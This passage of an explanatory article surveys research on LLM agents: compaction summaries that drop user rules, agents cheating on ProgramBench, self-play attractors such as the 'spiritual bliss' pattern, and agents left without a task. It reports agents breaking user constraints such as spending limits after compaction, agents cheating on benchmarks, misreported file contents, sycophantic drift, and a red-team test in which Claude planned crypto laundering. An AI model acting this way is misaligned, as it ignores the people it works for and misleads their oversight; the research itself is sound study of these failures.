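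These differences matter because the model that writes the summary may have more influence than the model that acts on it. Chen paired summaries from three models with agents from the same three. As an agent, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time with its own summary and 53% of the time with one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each combination had only 15 runs, but all three agents broke the rule at most 13% of the time with GLM's summaries.

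Across seven models, the agents in Chen's benchmark never broke a rule while it was in full view, but broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. In a larger pool of runs, some of which included text planted to make the summariser omit the rule, they never broke it when the summary contained it and broke it 38% of the time when it didn't. That is close to the 37% in the inbox experiment. Most of the increase came from rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, for which compaction raised the rate by 50 percentage points. The rate rose by only 6 points for rules against acts such as reading out a secret key, which models often refuse anyway because of their training.

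Chen asked for very short summaries, so ordinary harnesses may lose fewer rules. When the word limit went from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### Why good scores can hide lost constraints

Compaction did little harm to the task scores of most of the frontier models that Salle and colleagues tested. They compacted runs at limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench and two other long benchmarks, one in which agents reproduce research papers and one in which they train small language models. At the lowest limit, the GPT models compacted an average of 15 to 28 times per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with the limit. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

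The researchers attribute the good scores to where the information is stored. In these benchmarks the goal stays the same and the agent's work is in files on disk, so an agent that has lost the details of its own program can read it again. It can't recover a rule against using the internet that way, because no file contains the rule. Instructions that users add later in a real session are often not in any file either.

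A score of this kind also measures whether the program works, and an agent can build a working program while ignoring a limit on how to build it. Even permanently losing a rule does no harm until something gives the agent a reason to break it. Wang et al. and Chen both created such a reason in every run, but most benchmark runs lack one. Even with no rule, Chen's agents took the action the rule would have forbidden only 47% of the time, so more than half of the runs would have looked compliant.

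Scores can therefore fall only slightly even when summaries often lose rules. But the ProgramBench runs don't show that lost rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead lead to lost rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in the summary.

### Storing constraints separately

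The most direct remedy is to keep constraints out of the text that the model summarises. In Chen's version, called pinning, the harness stores each rule word for word and puts it back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context, so pinning didn't make them refuse more.

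To pin rules, the harness must first identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to read each user message separately and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness appended to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, and the share of correct choices in the compliance test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Because the model read only the user's messages, it took at most 13 seconds to process a history of 100,000 tokens.

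Extraction is simpler than summarisation because the extractor handles one message at a time and doesn't have to predict what the agent will need next. But it can't pick up a constraint that appears only in a file or tool result. A harness that keeps such a list would also need to remove constraints that the user has withdrawn. The 13 sessions with deletions suggest that the agent can still follow a summary that conflicts with a constraint on the list.

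### Checking a summary against the next steps

Once a summary has replaced the history, nothing in the context shows what the summary left out. Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, delays the replacement. While one process writes the summary, the agent continues from the full history, usually for two to four steps. A language model then checks whether the summary supports what the agent did in those steps and contains the facts the agent used. If the summary fails either check, the system repairs it before adopting it.

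This raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction on web research and coding tasks, with models of 9 and 36 billion weights. On coding tasks, running the two processes side by side without the check saved time but hardly changed accuracy, so the gain came from the check. The researchers attribute about 90% of compaction failures to omissions, and a comparison with the agent's next steps is well suited to finding these.

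But the check only covers what the agent needs soon. In the tests, which counted departures from the path to a solution, a bad summary usually led to a visible error within three steps. A constraint such as "don't send anything without asking me" may not matter for another fifty steps. It wouldn't appear in the agent's next few steps, so the check could pass a summary that omits it.

### Training with compaction in the loop

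An agent can also learn to write better summaries. Since a reward for the final result alone credits good and bad summaries alike, Jiang and colleagues add a more direct signal. After a compaction, they compare the model's next-token probabilities given the compacted history with those given the full one:

D = Σ KL( π(· | h̃ₜ, s) ‖ π(· | hₜ, s) )

The sum covers the tokens the agent writes up to the next compaction, and s is the text since the previous compaction. KL is the divergence defined earlier, so D is zero if the summary leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Training rewards summaries with a low D and also pushes the agent's later actions to match what the model would have done with the full history.

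The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The table shows the percentage of web research tasks (BrowseComp-Plus) and software repair tasks (SWE-bench Verified) that the model solved.

| Training | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without compaction | 128,000 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| None, with compaction | 32,000 | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task reward, with compaction | 32,000 | 58.2 | 46.8 |
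| RECAP, with compaction | 32,000 | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task reward, without compaction | 128,000 | 63.8 | 55.5 |

Before training, the small model scored 4 to 8.5 points lower with compaction, so not every agent maintains its score as the best frontier models do. RECAP recovered most of the difference between the two task-reward models on web research and about half of it on software. The software result depends on the weight given to the extra signal. Two of the four weights tried gave no gain over task reward alone, though the researchers chose the final weight on a separate set of problems.

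Jiang and colleagues measured whether tasks were solved, not whether constraints were retained. In principle, their signal could teach the summariser to keep a constraint, because D will be large if the model waits for approval when given the full history but deletes emails when given the compacted one. But this happens only if the constraint becomes relevant before the next compaction. After that, the "full" history itself begins with the earlier summary, so a constraint missing from that summary is missing from both histories being compared. Training of this kind therefore does little to teach the summariser to keep a rule that won't matter until much later.

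### Notes and memory files

Compaction doesn't change a note on disk, but the note affects the next token only when something loads it into the context. If the harness reloads a file of standing instructions after each compaction, a constraint in that file survives much as a pinned one does. Loading the file only once, at the start, doesn't protect the constraint in this way. When Chen put the rule in a memory entry inside the history, compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points, almost as much as when the rule was in a user message (50 points). Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept.

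Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to disk before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary, leaving the agent to decide whether to open it. Access to the history didn't improve task scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether it preserved more rules, but an agent has little reason to search an old transcript for a rule that its summary doesn't mention.

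Files preserve unwanted instructions just as well. If Yue did miss one of the "be proactive" lines, the agent could have loaded it in every new session, long after the conversation that led to it. A mistaken conclusion in an agent's note to itself can likewise survive any number of compactions.

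## What happens when copies of a model prompt each other

A model can read its own earlier words in a summary or a note. In self-play, two instances of the same model converse, and the harness gives each one the other's replies as user messages, so each responds to its copy as it would to a person.

Because they had the same training, both copies answer whatever arrives under the user tag, tend to agree with it, and write in the same style. A person who gets an overly enthusiastic reply usually answers in their own tone and moves on to what they wanted. A second copy is more likely to answer enthusiastically too, and the first copy then responds to that enthusiasm.

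A toy model shows what this can do. Let x measure how strongly a message shows some trait, such as praise for the other speaker, and suppose that each message depends only on the one before it:

x_next = 0.1 + 0.8x

The level of praise in each of the model's replies is 0.1 plus 80% of the level in the message it answers. With a person who never praises it, the model stays at 0.1. In self-play, praise rises from zero to 0.45 after ten turns and settles at 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A conversation that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.54 in ten turns and settles at the same value. This makes 0.5 an attractor, a pattern that repeated exchanges settle into from many starting points. If the multiplier is above 1, praise never settles. With a multiplier of 1.1, praise that starts at zero is above 1.5 after ten turns and above 16 after thirty.

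The example shows how two copies can end up far from the model's usual behaviour even though each reply differs only a little from the message before it. It is simplified, because a single number cannot represent a conversation and real traits have an upper limit.

### Texts that reproduce themselves

In the simplest setup, one model repeatedly receives only its own last output as the next prompt. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*. They counted a run as a loop when the same text had come back at regular intervals at least four times. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights typically took 13 steps to reach a loop, TinyDolphin (1.1 billion) took 21, and Mistral (7 billion) took about 191.

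In one run, TinyDolphin received random characters and asked for clarification. A few steps later it was answering its own offers of help with more offers, each ending "please let me know. I'm here to help!" If M(x) is the model's reply to the text x, then M(x) = x when the model returns the text unchanged. An offer of help comes close to this, because an assistant that receives one is likely to reply with another. Mistral kept changing small details, such as "essential" to "vital", so its replies repeated the meaning more than the wording. Stenzel and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but the step counts come from 15 runs per model.

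Paraphrasing produces a different loop. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated paraphrasing settles into stable two-step cycles, in which paraphrasing a text twice gives back the same text (M(M(x)) = x), according to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). A model that has to reword a text can't return it unchanged, so the shortest possible loop has two steps. If B is the likeliest rewording of A, and A the likeliest rewording of B, the model alternates between them.

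Stenzel and colleagues also let several models rewrite a shared pool of texts. TinyDolphin, the least flexible model, replied in English whatever the language of the prompt, so a multilingual pool soon contained only English. Another pool started as three passages from a declaration of human rights and ended as discussions of faulty CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

Loops like these don't depend on chat training. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, without a chat template or instructions. Each model saw only the other's latest output, which was limited to 50 tokens. They started conversations from 50 opening sentences, and 35 of these conversations became repetitive within 25 turns. One began with train stations at night and ended as a list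 of local places the writer likes to go, such as the post office and the bank.

The short outputs probably made repetition more likely, because once a 50-token text consists of one repeated phrase, the next model has nothing else to continue. The experiment also used two different base models, so it shows how easily language models repeat themselves but provides little evidence about copies of a tuned assistant that can read the whole conversation.

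### Where debates between copies end up

Ko and Geiping tested tuned models in longer exchanges. They chose 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, and had two instances debate each one for 20 turns. One system prompt gave reasons to support the proposal and the other gave reasons to oppose it. Each conversation opened with a neutral user message. The methods section lists ten models, but the main self-play results cover eight, and the debates between different models cover seven, which is the number given in the abstract. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself for only ten turns because of the cost.

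The researchers compared the conversations using embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers that a separate model computes for each message so that similar messages get similar lists. They subtracted each topic's average embedding so they could compare messages on different topics, such as zoos and taxes. All the models' messages started in roughly the same region of this space. Over the 20 turns they moved apart, and each model's final messages tended toward their own region.

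Ko and Geiping measured this with a basin separation score. For model A, with W(A) as the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre, the score is

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

where d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and one of B, and B is the model for which this distance is smallest. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers interpret any score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from the nearest other one.

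The score can't show that, because the distance can be rewritten as

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the two centres)²

Dividing by W(A) always gives a score of at least 1. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The squared distance between Nemotron's centre and Gemini Flash's, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.12, while Nemotron's own spread is 0.37. Groups of points can still be distinct at such distances in a space of 384 dimensions, but another measure is needed to show that they are.

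The researchers also report a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is close to zero, so the models' regions overlap a good deal. The models do differ, though, because random relabelling almost never produced a score that high.

An attractor should also bring conversations with different starting points closer together. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but grew for the other five models. The term "attractor" therefore fits most of these models only loosely, and Ko and Geiping themselves describe broad, "attractor-like" regions.

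Two further checks are more persuasive. When both instances had the neutral role of "discussant", the models' conversations still moved into separate regions, so the assigned sides of the debate didn't cause the separation. When the researchers repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the conversations ended in similar regions each time.

A language model also rated the messages for particular habits. Across all the conversations, average agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rebuttals and hedging became rarer and the tone more positive, although most of these agents were told to take opposite sides. Among the models, Grok 4.1 agreed least, and Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself almost three times as much as the next model, with remarks such as "The conversation was real and constrained."

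In the neutral debates, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposals and didn't become steadily more extreme. Conversations between copies can therefore grow warmer without pushing the copies' stated views further in one direction.

### Why some models pull harder than others

Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how far each one moved toward its partner. If s_A and s_B are the endpoints of models A and B in self-play on a topic, and m is A's endpoint after debating B, then the pull on A is

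α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A value of 0 means that A ended at its own self-play endpoint, and 1 means that it moved all the way to B's. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. On average, partners ended 24% closer together than their self-play endpoints were. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

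In the toy model, one model can also influence the other more strongly. Suppose model A follows the rule above and settles at 0.5 in self-play, while model B follows x_next = 0.08 + 0.2x and settles at 0.1. When they prompt each other, A settles at about 0.20 and B at about 0.12. A has moved 76% of the way to B's self-play level, while B has moved only 5% of the way to A's. B has more influence because its output depends less on the input it receives.

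Part of the measured pull is an artefact. If A debated itself again, it would end in a slightly different place, and the formula would count some of that random difference as movement toward B. Even a model unaffected by its partner would therefore have an average α above zero. This can't explain the whole ranking, because Claude Haiku's endpoints were about four times as spread out as Gemini Flash's, yet its α was half as large.

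The ratings of individual habits also suggest that models influence their partners. Models that debated Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite had the largest effect on flattery, and their partners used more of it than in self-play.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known attractor comes from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model, a report on its testing, describes how researchers connected two instances with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages containing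 only a stage direction for silence.

Anthropic's system card says that more than 90% of conversations reached philosophical discussions, but only that "most" reached the later themes. Ko and Geiping, however, write that more than 90% went through the whole progression.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic says that it didn't intentionally train the model to do this, and that the pattern has also appeared in other Claude models.

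The pattern sometimes developed even when Claude had a task. In automated tests for harmful behaviour, where another system questioned Claude, about 13% of conversations showed the pattern within 50 turns. In one of these conversations, Claude began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open."

When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but hadn't reached the spiritual stage. The later stages therefore seem to depend on a harness that keeps requesting replies after the conversation would naturally have ended, when each instance has little to respond to except the other's gratitude.

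Models other than Claude also show this pattern. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran self-play conversations of 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss stages and stayed there, while Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, identified the stages, so these results depend on its accuracy. The researchers also found that models gave more safe responses after self-play, and the most after conversations that had reached bliss, so the pattern doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous.

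The tendency toward spiritual behaviour may be weaker in later Claude models. *Section 5*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an automated audit found a reduction in it. But an audit isn't a free conversation between two copies, so this doesn't settle what Mythos Preview does in self-play.

### What could cause it

One explanation is the process in the toy model. Ko and Geiping attribute this explanation to *The Claude bliss attractor* (Alexander, 2025), which proposes that each instance returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. This fits both the rise in agreement over their debates and the spread of flattery from one model to its partner.

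But the explanation doesn't predict which tendency will grow. Opinions didn't become steadily more extreme in the neutral debates. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave eight models a questionnaire about the world, and on average the models rated it less good, less safe and less alive than people do. If self-play amplified the views a model expresses on its own, its conversations should become bleaker. Self-play more likely amplifies a manner of replying, such as warmth toward the other speaker, than a belief about the world.

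Ordinary repetition could account for the last stage. A message of a few emoji makes another one likely, much as the model kept adding places to the list of local places. This could happen in any model, so explaining it doesn't require a theory about assistants. Repetition doesn't explain why the conversations first turn to consciousness, or why different models arrive at similar spiritual language.

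A third possibility is that the model drifts away from the assistant character it learned in post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions as the normal assistant and as 275 other characters, such as a consultant and a ghost. They averaged the vectors for each, then subtracted the average across the characters from the assistant's average. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character.

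When Lu and colleagues pushed the models far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, poetic style, while Qwen more often claimed to be a person with a birthplace and years of experience. The link between this direction and spirituality seems to exist before post-training. When they pushed two base models toward the assistant end, the models completed the phrase "My job is to" with a religious or spiritual purpose much less often.

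They also tracked the models' positions on the axis over conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or asked about the models' own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So a model's position seems to depend more on the message it is answering than on where it was before. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its normal range.

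In self-play, the latest user message comes from a copy that may also have drifted. If both instances write about their own nature, each sends the other the kind of message that causes drift, and neither sends a request for a recipe or a bug fix. That would explain the topic and style of the bliss conversations better than the other two accounts do. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues tested neither Claude nor self-play.

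Drift from the assistant can't be the general cause of attractors, either, because TinyDolphin's loop of offers of help moved toward a caricature of an assistant. A model may also start talking about its inner life without a copy of itself to talk to. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably claimed to have experiences when prompts directed a single instance to keep attending to its own processing. The subject of the conversation may therefore matter as much as the second instance.

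The explanations are compatible, and each best fits a different part of the bliss pattern. An open-ended prompt and a partner that is also an AI make the models' own nature an obvious subject, which could start the drift. Mutual agreement could then strengthen the tone, and repetition could dominate once the messages are short. Experiments haven't isolated the effect of each step.

Lu and colleagues developed a method that could help. Activation capping prevents a model's internal vector h from moving too far from the assistant end:

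h ← h + v · max(τ − h·v, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 2, the method adds 3 units along the axis. If the model is above 5, the method changes nothing. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous character, without lowering overall performance on four ordinary benchmarks.

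Running self-play with the cap on would test the third explanation directly. If drift causes the bliss pattern, capped instances should not reach the spiritual stage, though they might still amplify each other's warmth and keep thanking each other as ordinary assistants.

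## What agents do when nobody gives them a task

In Anthropic's self-play conversations, the prompt gave each instance complete freedom, but each still had a partner to answer. A single agent with the same freedom can respond only to its own notes and the results of its own actions. Some researchers report that such agents design algorithms or build towers of blocks, while others report agents that read the same files repeatedly until the run ends.

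### Ten cycles without a task

Szeider ran six models from 2025 three times each without giving them a task. Each finished response started the next cycle, and the agents' only tools were for saving memories and messaging a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the operator normally wrote only in reply to an agent.

All 18 agents found something to do. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent studied how ants mark good routes with scent, proposed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad ones, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but it found four bugs by working through the code.

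In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by writing to the operator, but it started by reading its notes. In the remaining seven, the agent reflected on its own nature. A Claude Opus 4.1 agent began with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after its owners replace every plank, then asked what its own identity consists of.

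GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.1 reflected on itself in all three. Grok 4 showed each pattern once. Szeider used low temperatures of 0 to 0.2, which make token choice less random, so that setting may explain some of the consistency between runs of the same model.

The system prompt tells the model that it has "no external task and can do what you want". But it also describes the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and adds "you must proactively choose what to explore". To a model trained to follow system prompts, these are instructions, and doing nothing would disobey them.

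The prompt may also have influenced the choice of subject. It describes the agent's cycles, memories and operator, and the agents had no files or web pages to investigate. Their own situation was therefore an obvious subject, and 11 of the 18 made it their main one. The operator also influenced what the Gemini agent studied. When the agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. The agent adopted this as its purpose and spent the next cycles studying emergence.

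### Agents that read the records and leave them alone

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four folders of public-service records for agents to work on. The folders covered a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each contained open issues, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it, so the agent never had a new event to react to.

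They ran each of ten models 15 times in each folder with each of four prompts, a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. Three prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth was a request for a short text file summarising the files in the folder.

Under the open-ended prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit task, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. So in at least 36% of the runs with the explicit task, the agent produced something without opening any of the records.

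Across the whole study, agents used 27.3% of their turns to re-read files and 7.9% to read a record for the first time. Each folder held only nine to eleven records besides the introductory files, so an agent that keeps going without writing soon has nothing new to read. The agents could end a run with a "finish" action, but in 80.3% of open-ended runs they wrote no file and continued until the turn or time limit.

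In two runs in the waterways folder, both with the prompt "Do what you want", neither model wrote anything, but only one stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once, stated that its understanding was complete and finished at turn 9. Mistral Small repeated its actions for all 50 turns, and at turn 50 it re-read the introductory file it had opened at turn 1.

Kozachek and Srivastava later added a prompt that resembles a vague request from a colleague: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The table shows the percentage of open-ended runs in which each model produced something, alongside percentages for its behaviour under this directed prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in the directed runs because the provider had stopped offering the older model.

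| Model | Produced something (open-ended) | Said it needed an instruction (directed) | Named an open issue (directed) | Worked on an open issue (directed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 / 4.5 | 32.2 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3 | 38.3 | 53.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.4 | 45.0 | 98.3 | 1.7 |
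| Mistral Small | 3.3 | 41.7 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2.2 | 56.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The directed prompt hardly changed the behaviour of the nine models from the main study. They produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% under the open-ended prompts. They named an open issue in 59% of directed runs but worked on one in only 3.1%.

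A high production rate doesn't mean the work is useful. In 52% of its open-ended runs, Apertus wrote only boilerplate, such as very short or generic files. In one typical run, Llama spent 36 turns listing directories, created four empty directories and wrote the same generic file three times.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually worked on an open issue, but in 35% of its directed runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. The directed prompt probably doesn't explain its activity, because in a small repeat with "Do what you want" and the city budget folder, 13 of 15 runs ended with a file whose contents the researchers could check against the records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in a different harness, Claude Code, so the results don't show how much the model itself differs from Claude Sonnet 4.

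### Why the two studies look so different

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results. In Szeider's three runs, it saved an average of 23 memories and spent its cycles reflecting and experimenting on itself. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, it wrote a file about the records only roughly half the time. The other models may still explain part of the difference, because Szeider tested leading models of 2025, while Kozachek and Srivastava tested mostly small or inexpensive ones.

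The prompts and tools also differ. Szeider's system prompt includes a request to explore, which "Do what you want" lacks. An agent with a folder can use up its turns reading, but Szeider's agents could read only their own memories and the operator's replies. They couldn't end a run, and each new cycle began with the agent's own plan already in the history.

The studies count activity differently too. Szeider placed every run in one of three active patterns, so an agent that wrote philosophy for ten cycles counts as active. Kozachek and Srivastava label such text reflection, which doesn't count as production unless the agent also creates something or sets itself a task.

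Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributes. But having records to work on seems to matter little on average. In an earlier experiment, Kozachek put the same ten models in a nearly empty folder, and 16.0% of open-ended runs produced something, compared with 18.7% with records. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Among individual models, though, the rate was higher with records for Claude Sonnet 4 (32.2% against 10.7%) and lower for Llama (33.9% against 49.3%).

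### Tasks that agents set themselves

Choosing a task can also be a fixed step in the harness. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent based on the small model Qwen3-4B to propose a task and solve it whenever the user hadn't given one. It proposed a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs to recognise square numbers. The researchers point out that these are common exercises in training data.

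The agent explored its files only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. It also repeated tasks. Only a file of notes carried over between runs, so the agent might propose a task again if it hadn't recorded finishing it. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers told it to record each task, what it did and the result. These are qualitative observations of one small model. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares models with people and finds that models and people choose different goals.

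Newer models choose more varied activities. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents read text descriptions of the island and moved by typing commands. Each run lasted 30 hours. Every hour, the harness restored the island and started a new session, in which the agent kept only the files it had written.

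The agents built towers, climbed hills, used the ring as a basketball hoop and tested the island's physics. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it while jumping, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. One agent laid out a different shape on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It had written a list of its shapes as a record, but the list worked as a prompt, because the agent began each session by reading it and then chose a shape that was missing.

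Notes like these affected later work. The researchers gave the 13 agents an hour to build as many five-block towers as they could, and gave the same task to 13 new agents that had no notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the new ones. Erasing one agent's notes on how to make more blocks with the rock reduced its average from six towers to two.

Wrong notes also affected how agents behaved. One agent had recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Nobody had given the agent this belief, but once it was in the notes, the harness put it into the system prompt at the start of every session.

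### How wording and framing change activity

The island agents had no assigned goal, but their instructions encouraged activity. A file in their workspace included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever the model ended its turn, the harness sent the user message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents for 30 hours without the file and with a shorter system prompt. Keeping an agent active for that long still requires a harness that calls the model again each time it stops.

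Kozachek and Srivastava tested rewordings such as "It is entirely up to you what you do" with two models. Llama still produced mostly boilerplate, and Qwen still wrote few files. But the share of runs in which Llama produced anything ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the wording and the folder. In the course catalogue folder, Qwen generated a statement that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original "Do what you want", in none with one rewording and in all with another. Each rewording had only ten runs per model and folder, so some of this variation is chance.

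The largest change of framing comes from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a public experiment in which six agents ran for about twelve weeks with access to the internet, social media accounts and a budget. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the inbox incident. Its default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant, included the sentence "You have no independent goals" and instructed the agent to stay silent when idle.

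At first, the agents mostly reacted to messages. The researchers then removed the earlier instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also relabeled "Assistant" and "User" as "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read. Afterwards, the agents started far more conversations on their own.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the framing, because Masumori and colleagues kept changing the software during the run, as they acknowledge. They counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes, so it could still have followed a scheduled call from the harness. The new description is also an instruction. A model told that it is a living thing may write more messages because it is following its prompt, just as a model told to be an assistant does when it waits for messages.

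### What could explain inaction

Judging by what the agents wrote, having no way to ask users what they wanted could explain only a minority of the inaction in Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs. The agents had no action for contacting anyone. Among the open-ended runs with records, agents said they needed an instruction in 32.4%, and 83.0% ended without a file. In about 62% of the runs that ended without a file, the agent neither said it needed an instruction nor said that the files should stay as they were.

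Whether the agents said they needed instructions also had little connection with what they did. In the nearly empty folder, they said so in only 1.2% of runs, but they didn't produce more. Gemma said so in 57% of open-ended runs and 3% of directed ones, and produced nothing in either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so in 97% of its directed runs but worked on an open issue in 87%.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested whether agents ask for a missing task when they can. They stopped real runs partway, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the model that it could either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking for the task in 81.3% of responses in a set of simulated household tasks and 94.6% in a simulated shop, but in only 36.7% in a set of science tasks. The rest of its responses were questions about the task.

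In household runs where the history suggested a specific next step, such as when the agent had picked up an object and walked to a shelf, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses. When the history left open which object or place to choose, it acted in 28.9%. Liu and colleagues sorted existing situations into these two groups and didn't edit the histories, so the groups may differ in other ways. But the task was hidden in both, so the history is the most likely reason for the gap.

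This suggests how an agent could be busy in one study and idle in another. The likely continuation of a transcript is to complete an operation already under way or, after 20 turns of listing and reading files, to read another. That would explain the re-reading, but Kozachek and Srivastava didn't test it by changing the history, for example by inserting a turn in which the agent had already written something useful.

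Cloos and colleagues' experience also suggests that the transcript contributes to idling. When a session ran for several hours, their agents became less active and often fell into idling loops, even with compaction. Starting a new session every hour helped. A restart removes the repetitive text but keeps the agent's files. It also restores the island and sends a new opening message, so the shorter transcript may not be the only reason restarts helped.

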